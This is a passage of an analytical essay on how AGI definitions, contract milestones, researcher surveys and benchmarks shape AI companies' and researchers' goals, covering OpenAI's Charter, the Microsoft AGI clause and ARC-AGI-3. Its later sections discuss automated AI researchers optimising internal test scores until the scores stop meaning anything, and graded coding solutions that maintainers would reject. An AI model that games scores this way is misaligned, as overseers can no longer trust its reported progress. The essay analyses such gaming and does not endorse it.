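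Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as turning from future AGI toward present-day questions of power and economics. The unit of progress also changed somewhat. The Charter dates other developments relative to AGI, referring to AI's impact before AGI, late-stage AGI development, and the path to AGI. Altman now writes of "each successive level of AI capability", with society adapting to each level in turn. He also names a few technologies by what they do, such as countermeasures that work against any pathogen and models that secure open-source software. These are specific enough for the security specialist in the flaw-finding example to record, though Altman gives no budget or date for either.

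OpenAI still sets milestones, however. The Decoder reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to define what that means when they get there.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

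Whether the trigger applies depends heavily on what AGI means. Suppose a careful rival has a 60% chance of building, within two years, a system that outperforms people at most office work, but only a 10% chance of building one that also outperforms them at most physical work. OpenAI would have to help the rival if it defined AGI by office work alone, but could keep competing if its definition included physical work. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, and would have strong commercial reasons to decide that it wasn't.

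OpenAI has nevertheless cited the promise as a restraint on its own behaviour. *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents it, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap was never very tight. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire, a technology news site, found in court records, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". OpenAI has since removed it. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured, according to Gioino. Since October 2025 all shareholders have held ordinary stock with no limit on what they can earn, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

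Altman did not repeat the promise to assist a rival in the 2026 principles. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could amount to a joint pause, but he does not say what would trigger it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, since the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. But Altman pledged to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, and he gave no reason for leaving out the promise.

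OpenAI did not seem to be preparing to help its rivals in early 2026. Desmarais recounts that Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and that OpenAI took its place by signing a deal with the Department of War. Anthropic describes itself as safety-focused, so it is an obvious candidate for the kind of project OpenAI had promised to help. Still, taking Anthropic's customer did not break that promise, because nobody had established that Anthropic was close to AGI.

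### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

A milestone should be most likely to influence behaviour when a contract ties large sums of money to reaching it. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract from 2019 to 2026, and its terms changed several times.

| Terms | Who could declare AGI | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licences would not cover the AGI system |
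| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, but only once its systems could earn early investors about $100 billion | Microsoft could lose access to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agreed | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and the revenue share would end, but it could use models and products until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, because payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 regardless |

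When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion, it said that building a product to cover its costs would change its focus. It planned instead to license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's later account of the arrangement, in which the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

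The contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page document contains almost exactly the Charter's definition. OpenAI had described AGI differently when it announced the deal, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A system that made discoveries in physics, law and music but could not run a warehouse or a restaurant might meet that description without meeting the contract's definition.

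According to The Information, a technology news site, Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about the clause signing away the company's rights to AGI, because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy.

By 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion, according to a later report by The Information that Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Willison takes this to mean that any system capable of earning that much would now be AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the profit test was added to the older definition, so a system would have to meet both. The words "only when" fit The Decoder's reading better.

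The profit test makes more sense as protection for Microsoft than as a measure of what AI can do. Microsoft could not lose its access until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay what it owed. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo in which the company's target return on its $13 billion investment was $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the target doubles in a little under four years. If the definition of AGI followed the target, a system that counted as AGI in 2025 might, unchanged, not count in 2029.

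As AI improved, OpenAI's right to declare AGI on its own caused tension with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that the right looked like a bargaining tool for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Under the new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an expert panel had to verify it. If OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft had come to $5 billion a year, verification in 2028 instead of 2029 would have saved OpenAI roughly $5 billion. Outsiders could not predict the panel's verdict because the companies did not publish the definition it would apply. In a joint statement on 27 February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft wrote that the definition and the process had not changed, but again did not give the definition.

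Two months later the companies abandoned the idea. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April make its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agrees. It adds, citing The Information, that the immediate reason for the new negotiations was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared might breach the existing contract. The companies therefore dropped the milestone because of a dispute over cloud computing, not because of a discovery about AI.

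The vagueness of AGI may still have contributed to the switch to fixed dates. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that a contractual milestone should be concrete and easy to observe, and that AGI was neither, while OpenAI needed enormous amounts of cash. Both companies presented the fixed dates as more predictable. The clause had caused them almost no trouble when AGI seemed remote, but by 2026 neither could plan around a date that depended on an undefined event.

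### What other companies' missions name

Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Anthropic wants to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said at its launch in June 2024 that it had "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Meta's corporate mission is about human connection, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it aimed to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Microsoft's mission is to empower every person and organisation on the planet to achieve more.

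| Company | What the mission names | Technology it singles out | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A benefit from a future system | AGI | AGI arrives and leaves many people no better off |
| Google DeepMind | A benefit | None beyond AI | AI that does more harm than good, though the mission sets no test |
| Anthropic | A transition | Transformative AI | A catastrophe along the way, whoever caused it |
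| Safe Superintelligence | A system, which is also the only product | Superintelligence | Never building it, or building an unsafe one |
| Meta (2025 aim) | A product for individuals | Personal superintelligence | Most people don't have it, or it doesn't serve their own goals |
| Microsoft | A benefit | None | Customers achieve no more than before |

The missions differ most in what they rule out. Safe Superintelligence would contradict its founding statement if it spent a year selling a chatbot. Anthropic could cite its mission to justify building the most powerful model in the world, because a leading company has more influence over the transition, or to justify stopping, because powerful models make the transition more dangerous. Microsoft's mission would suit a company that does no work on AI. An outsider can learn very little about how a company will spend its money from a mission that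 is compatible with almost any decision.

None of the six singles out a protective technology, such as a tool that repairs software or detects new diseases. Microsoft came closest to naming technologies by their function in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve particular purposes, including medical diagnosis. The proposal covered only his division, and Microsoft did not change its company mission.

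### Whether the wording changed what companies did

Musk v. OpenAI did not settle whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of breaching a charitable trust by turning itself into a business. AGI was central to the claim, but the judge barred both sides from going into detail about its risks, partly to spare the jury, according to The Information. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation because he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jury did not rule on the merits. The lawsuit did make many internal documents public. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of them and cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's case.

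The documents give some support to the view that missions exist to attract money and staff. In August 2016, when Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a cloud customer, an internal slide deck described the nonprofit as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed a "halo effect" among the benefits of a deal. Two years later Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans, because he couldn't imagine they had funded an open project for it to become a closed, profit-making one. Scott evidently thought the donors had paid for the mission as OpenAI first wrote it.

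The mission seems to have mattered less in winning Microsoft's first billion dollars. In 2017 Microsoft executives turned down a large computing deal with OpenAI because they thought it was far too expensive, and Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, saw no sign of an immediate breakthrough in AGI when he visited. By 2019 Scott had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. He and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had decided that OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than other approaches. Hood expected most of the money to come from selling cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft publicly presented the investment as support for beneficial AGI, but in private Microsoft's leaders justified it by competition and technical opportunity.

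A revenue goal had a much clearer effect on OpenAI's conduct. Mira Murati, then a vice president, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott had said OpenAI must reach this target to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. In response, OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing team and its business with large companies. In its tax filing for the same year, OpenAI still described its mission as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return.

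OpenAI can reply that it needed revenue to reach AGI. In its account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI says that progress on a system that played the video game Dota convinced its researchers in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. If so, the AGI milestone may have influenced OpenAI's priorities indirectly, by committing it to a plan that only large investors could fund. But this account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in 2019 that building a product would change its focus. By that standard, OpenAI's priorities did shift, and the documents suggest that Microsoft's money was the immediate cause.

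Having "safely" in its mission statement did not stop OpenAI from dissolving a safety team. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 and removed "safely" from the mission statement 18 months later. In May 2024, however, it also set up a Safety and Security Committee, which still oversees the whole company.

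Enforcing a mission also takes information and power. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived, but two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. When the board dismissed Altman as chief executive a year later, many employees threatened to resign. Microsoft offered to hire the whole team, which it estimated would cost roughly $25 billion, and Altman returned within a week. A board that could not enforce its decision to remove the chief executive would also have struggled to declare AGI and take away Microsoft's licence, whatever the contract allowed.

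The contract probably influenced Microsoft's own research. The October 2025 terms newly allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and Suleyman announced a superintelligence team nine days later. Microsoft was already training its own models, so the team may partly have been a new name for existing work, but the timing makes sense if the earlier contract had been restricting Microsoft's research.

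Altman believes the goal itself affects people. Desmarais quotes him as writing in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". Altman knows the industry well, but in the quoted passage he doesn't name a decision that the goal changed.

One email comes closer to showing a choice between research projects. In early 2018, while OpenAI was working on a system to beat the best human players at Dota, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, proposed a collaboration to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Horvitz wanted to work on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans", which would have meant building tools for people to use. He told colleagues that the call was friendly but he sensed little interest. He guessed that the Dota work reflected Musk's wish to show people why they should worry about AI, which is a different motive from wanting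 to reach AGI. This is only Horvitz's account, and OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons to pass, such as having too few staff or believing that games were the quickest way to improve its methods.

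## How the unit affects researchers' forecasts and choice of work

Anonymous surveys are probably a better guide than company mission statements to what people in the field expect and want, because respondents have less to gain from what they say than companies do. Surveys also allow experiments. If a survey randomly assigns each researcher a question about one of two units of progress, a large difference between the two groups' answers must come from the questions. It is harder to learn why researchers choose one project over another. That evidence comes from archives, interviews and published papers, and most of it can't separate the effect of the unit from the effects of money, hardware and success.

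### Forecasts for every task and every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiment of this kind in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed about 18,500 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Most groups had replied at similar rates, but the share of industry researchers among respondents was only about 60% of their share among non-respondents.

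Each person saw a randomly chosen set of questions. About 1,700 people gave usable forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question, answered by 774 people, covered "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and excluded work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

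In 2023, the combined forecasts gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap is odd. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were just as odd, since they came after the date for every task, which includes surgery and AI research. In the first round of the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 97 of the 352 respondents answered the question about full automation, and their combined forecast put it 122 years away. In all three rounds, the forecast date for full automation was more than 60 years after the date for every task.

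Respondents were assigned their questions at random, so the gap is an effect of the questions, though it is less clear which part of them caused it. Only the people forecasting tasks read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people forecasting occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case could have made them more cautious. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or forgot that the question was about feasibility.

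That last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question had told people to leave deployment out. Language models drafted most of that report, so a person may not have made the mistake. Still, the word "occupation" brings to mind real workplaces, with their managers, customers and laws, in a way that "task" does not.

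A second experiment within the survey better isolates the cause of a difference in forecasts, though it varied the form of the answer, not the unit. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given years and supplied the probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition of the milestone, but the second group's answers implied forecast waits that were twice as long.

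| What researchers forecast | Years from 2023 to an even chance |
|---|---:|
| Every task, supplying the years | 17 |
| Every task, supplying the probabilities | 34 |
| Every task, both forms combined | 24 |
| Every occupation, both forms combined | 93 |

In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then extended that rate into the future. The median result was 19 years, close to the forecast for tasks and far from the one for occupations.

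The single dates also depend on how the survey answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning thousands of answers into one curve requires judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining those curves. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. Suppose that 51 out of 100 people are certain that a milestone will arrive within 20 years and 49 are certain that it will take at least 200. The average curve passes 50% by year 20. If two people move from the first group to the second, it doesn't pass 50% until year 200 or later. Real answers are less extreme, but a date like 2116 can depend heavily on how many people think the milestone is very remote.

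The unit affects how fast the field seems to be moving as well as how far it has to go. Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for AI to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The same surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. Those dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The year's progress would therefore have looked much larger to someone following the general milestones than to someone following the tasks. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a task expected within eight years can't move 13 years closer. But that limit doesn't explain the changes since 2016. Of the 18 tasks that can be compared, 15 had moved later by 2023, while the date for AI to do every task had moved 14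 years earlier.

### How the forecasts have fared

Specific tasks are easier to check against events than general milestones. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it would take 22 years before AI could routinely come up with and prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish, and 27 years before it could solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of results from AI. Both forecasts now look decades too late, even though a proof that people helped to steer would not meet the survey's condition that AI solve the problem "without more input from humans".

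Researchers did better on software security. They expected AI to be able to find and patch a flaw in a widely used open-source project within ten years, and within two and a half years Mythos Preview was finding thousands of serious flaws. It is too early to judge their forecasts for physical work, such as 17 years for wiring a new house.

They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced a publishable theorem. They may have ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people, since far more people can write a readable story than prove a new theorem, and paid too little attention to how easily the results can be scored. A computer can often check whether a proof is correct, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reinforce the ones that succeed, but no such check exists for whether a novel is good.

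Better definitions would not have removed all the error or disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

### Whether researchers put AGI first

Researchers who forecast AGI do not necessarily want it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community about goals as part of a study of the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% did research in companies and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. In the same survey, 76% thought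 that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The 77% is weaker evidence against AGI as a goal than it looks. The two options are compatible, because someone could want both AGI and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and few people would choose an unacceptable one. Respondents also picked which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so presumably fewer than 475 people, who had some particular interest in AGI, answered the questions about it. Most did not want AGI research to stop. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, the majority either opposed a halt until researchers could fully control such systems or thought nobody could enforce one.

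A larger and newer survey asked researchers about their attitudes and worries instead of their forecasts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers contacted in the summer of 2024 through papers posted online. The response rate was 7.6%, lower than Grace and colleagues achieved. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%), while only 3% of researchers named a threat to humanity's existence.

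In Grace and colleagues' survey, by contrast, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. Both results can be true of the same people, because someone may think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe decades from now and still worry most about fraud this year. But newspaper readers would get a very different idea of the profession depending on which survey they saw.

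O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for the probability of passing a threshold hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. This seems a little unfair to Grace and colleagues, who asked each person for three points on a probability curve and stressed how widely the answers differed. The better objection is that whoever writes the questions decides which events are worth forecasting. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI and a member of the panel behind its 2025 study, declined to take the 2023 survey for roughly this reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his view that the way the questions are framed promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

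Recent surveys are scarce for a field that changes so fast. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has had trouble with wording. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, objected that its report gave probabilities for several scenarios although nobody had asked the experts for probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed the text.

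None of these surveys asked people to account for how they had spent the past year, but one result suggests that researchers' work can differ from what they believe is important. Grace and colleagues described the concern that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. If researchers' views of what is important don't determine what they work on, the way the field rewards them may have more influence.

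### How a benchmark steers research

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 planted software flaws. One team's method finds 60. A rival method finds 45, but explains each flaw well enough for a programmer to fix it. Reviewers can easily compare the two scores, so a leading conference accepts the first team's paper and rejects the rival's. The first team cites its score in a grant application. New doctoral students download its code because beating 60 is the quickest way to publish a paper. Two years later, thirty groups have raised the first method's score to 85, and the rival team has run out of money. The gap between 85 and 45 now seems to show that the first idea was better, even though it received far more work.

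Computer chess is the classic example. The historian Nathan Ensmenger studied how chess became a standard experiment for AI, and how that affected research, especially in the 1970s, in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2012). Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists bred because it was cheap and multiplied quickly, and AI researchers hoped that chess would be equally convenient for studying thought. The most successful programs used an algorithm called minimax, which looks several moves ahead and picks the move that leaves the opponent's best reply as weak as possible. Such a program plays better when it looks further ahead, so it improves with faster computers. Programs designed to imitate how people pick out a few promising moves were harder to write and lost games. Researchers ended up with very strong chess programs but learned little about human thinking from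 them. John McCarthy, who had named the field, complained that it was as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

This comes close to a distortion, because many of the people involved had said they wanted to understand intelligence, and McCarthy rejected the result by that standard. Anyone who only wanted a program to beat the world champion had no reason to complain. Ensmenger uses historical evidence to trace how one choice led to another, which is better than a correlation alone. But no second field of AI chose a different game, so we can't say how much would have changed.

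In the board game Go, whether researchers have more work to do depends on how they measure a program's success. If only wins count, they reached the goal in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Grace and colleagues instead asked when a program would beat the best players after practising on only as many games as they had. They cite estimates that Lee had played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million, or 2,000 times as many. A program can easily play huge numbers of games against itself, so developers have little reason to make it learn from fewer games when only wins count.

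In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Bernard Koch and David Peterson extend the argument to the whole field, using interviews with researchers and computational analysis of the field's history. They write that until the late 1980s, AI researchers worked much like other basic scientists, exploring freely and relying on each other's judgement of what counted as progress. When the results disappointed and funding shrank, the US government pushed the field toward measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest, with researchers competing to make the most accurate predictions on a shared set of data. This made the goal clear to newcomers and let funders see whether the work was going well. But Koch and Peterson argue that it also led to an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone relies on the same approach, in this case ever-larger deep learning models.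 Work on making models explainable, less harmful or more energy-efficient was not rewarded as well.

They do not present this as a simple failure. The narrow approach produced extraordinary results, which are hard to reconcile with the view that science advances only by free exploration.

The order of events fits their explanation, and the interviews make the mechanism believable, but neither isolates the effect of benchmarks. Deep learning also spread because of faster chips and more data, and because it worked. Researchers had been competing on benchmarks for about two decades before deep learning took over, and other methods won for most of that time. Benchmarks may therefore be a better explanation for how quickly the field converged than for why it converged on deep learning.

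Researchers' papers also reflect these rewards. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They noted, sentence by sentence, each quality for which researchers praised their own work, and found 59. Performance, efficiency, novelty and the ability to generalise were among the most common. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

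These findings only describe successful papers, so they do not show whether papers were cited because they stressed performance, or whether researchers stressed performance because reviewers expected it. Some researchers may have chosen a project for its social value and left that out because nobody would ask. But a student who read the 100 papers to learn what the field admires would probably conclude that researchers do not need to justify pursuing better performance or mention usefulness.

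### The goal lottery

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe the pursuit of top scores as an example of the goal lottery, in which people adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. Scores often predict a model's performance in use poorly because test questions leak into the training data, developers tune models to the test, and real data is more varied. Researchers pursue them anyway because a top score brings reputation and money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also see the goal lottery in definitions of AGI based on economic value, which suit a company that needs revenue but leave out scientific and social reasons for choosing a goal.

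Salvaggio, one of the paper's co-authors, emphasises the materials of AI research in his own account of the idea. The field relies heavily on consumer data and social media metrics because both are abundant, and the resulting systems may not suit the problems people most need to solve. He also suggests that people who already believe in AGI are the ones who choose to work on it, since few students would train for a career building something they thought impossible or undesirable. If so, a survey that found more enthusiasm for AGI in AGI laboratories than elsewhere would not show that working there had changed anyone's mind.

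To show that a goal won a lottery, one has to show that people adopted it because of incentives or luck and that it did not deserve to be adopted. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue from other people's studies in a position paper and do not test either claim on a sample of goals. Their evidence that strong incentives exist is good, but the claim about merit is harder to defend in general, because a benchmark may be worth pursuing for a few years and then stop being useful.

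Their own historical example unexpectedly supports the use of benchmarks, because one did much to end the mistaken neglect of deep learning. For decades most researchers had neglected it, partly because reviewers and funders favoured other approaches, while companies invested heavily in "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules. In 2012 a deep learning model won ImageNet, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs, by so wide a margin that sceptics had to take notice, and much of the field changed course within a few years. Without a public score, deep learning researchers would have had to persuade the reviewers and funders who had been turning them down.

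The same doubt applies to benchmarks meant to correct the field, such as François Chollet's ARC puzzles. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are "somewhat skeptical" that the benefit outweighs the harm, because in practice ARC gives developers another high score to chase, and the winner gets intense press attention.

### ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch AI's own work

The latest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, gives a system a series of small interactive environments and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz,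 2026). A setup is the software around a model, which can determine, for example, what the model sees and what it can carry over between steps.

A few days after Astra's release, Epoch AI (2026) published a different kind of test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met the standard on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

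| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 100% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 70.3% | 79% |
| Epoch AI's index of benchmarks | roughly equal | roughly equal |
| Epoch AI's own work, graded by hand | 65% | 82% |

Critics of benchmarks could cite almost every row. Astra has the headline score, but Fable did better when both used the standard setup. Unless Astra's two runs differed in some other way, changing the software around the model added nearly 30 points to its score. This comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as public results get, and a company would have little reason to make such a change for a test nobody was watching. The two models tie on the index, but one was 17 points better at the work, a difference that a laboratory judging its progress by the index would have missed.

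On the other reading, the benchmark measured a weakness that nobody could otherwise have quantified. In March, models that could already write software and answer exam questions failed almost completely at something any person can do. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, a real gain that adapted software cannot explain. Adapting the setup is not necessarily a trick either, since customers also use a model together with the software around it. If a company wants models that can cope with unfamiliar situations, and the benchmark leads it to work harder on that, the benchmark has helped the company pursue its own aim.

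To choose between the readings, we would need to know what the extra effort produced. Developers might have made models better at learning in general, or they might have let them practise on thousands of similar games. The scores are compatible with both. Epoch AI's results give some reason to suspect that the skill is narrower than the scores imply, but they come from six models and one small organisation whose staff wrote the tasks and graded the answers. The cause of the gap between Astra and Fable is also unclear. OpenAI may have trained its model more closely to benchmarks, or Epoch AI's work may happen to suit Claude. Developers could also start training models to write the reports that Epoch AI likes, in which case its grades would rise faster than the models' usefulness to anyone else.

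### What automated researchers would aim for

People still choose most of these targets. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed doubts, for a reason that concerns units of progress, that such systems would improve their successors very quickly until they surpassed people at everything. Many people expect this, and in Grace and colleagues' survey the median researcher gave about an even chance that an argument of this kind was broadly correct.

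Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. Code is easy to practise because the text of a program is the work itself and a computer can run it. For most other work, the internet holds advice and commentary but no step-by-step record of someone doing it and how it turned out. For example, Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion, but Reed thinks the same training is a poor way to make it win. A model that learned more from each example would not solve this, since many tasks have no examples to learn from. Simulation would not solve it either, because some facts, such as what customers will pay for, don't exist until customers choose.

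So automated researchers confined to a data centre would have to judge each new model by internal tests. They would keep whatever raised the scores, and the scores would gradually stop reflecting what the tests were supposed to measure. Reed's best evidence is about software, where scoring is supposed to be easy. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An automated researcher would find it even harder to tell whether it had made a model better at running a company. Reed concludes that AI will become superhuman in most kinds of work only after companies have deployed it there and learned from the results.

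Reed's argument about how fast AI will improve also applies to which goals get the most work. An automated researcher can run thousands of experiments toward a goal that a computer can score, but hardly any toward one that takes a hospital two years to assess. Most of the work would therefore go to the first goal, even if everyone involved cared equally about both.

Human researchers already have the same bias. Reed quotes Zhengdong Wang, who says that researchers want an important problem and a clear way to measure progress on it, and then "they just wanna optimise it". Automation might therefore only exaggerate an existing bias. It could even weaken the bias if cheap research labour made it practical to study goals that are slow and tedious to assess.

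Other replies concern the claim about practice. One of Reed's readers points out that models sometimes improve suddenly, after a long period in which they seem only to have memorised their examples, so enough practice on narrow tasks might eventually carry over to others. The same reader expects companies to deploy AI first in industries where that is easy, which would provide much of the missing feedback. Reed also considers whether automated researchers could invent a system that learns any job while doing it, as people do. Reed answers that they couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide variety of real problems for testing. ARC-AGI-3 is a partial counterexample, because it supplies unfamiliar problems, in the form of games, that run entirely on a computer. It is not yet known whether a system that can learn new games can also learn new jobs.

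Reed warns readers to expect "bombastic claims", and the essay is a prediction with some suggestive examples, not a study of any laboratory. Evidence since May 2026 has been mixed. The mathematical results fit the argument well because proofs are easy to check, and the weaknesses that Epoch AI found in research tasks also fit it. But METR reported in November that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. This counts against the most extreme version of Reed's view, that models stop improving where their work can't be scored, though the improvement may come from the real-world use that Reed thinks they need.

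## Using capability thresholds to decide on safety measures

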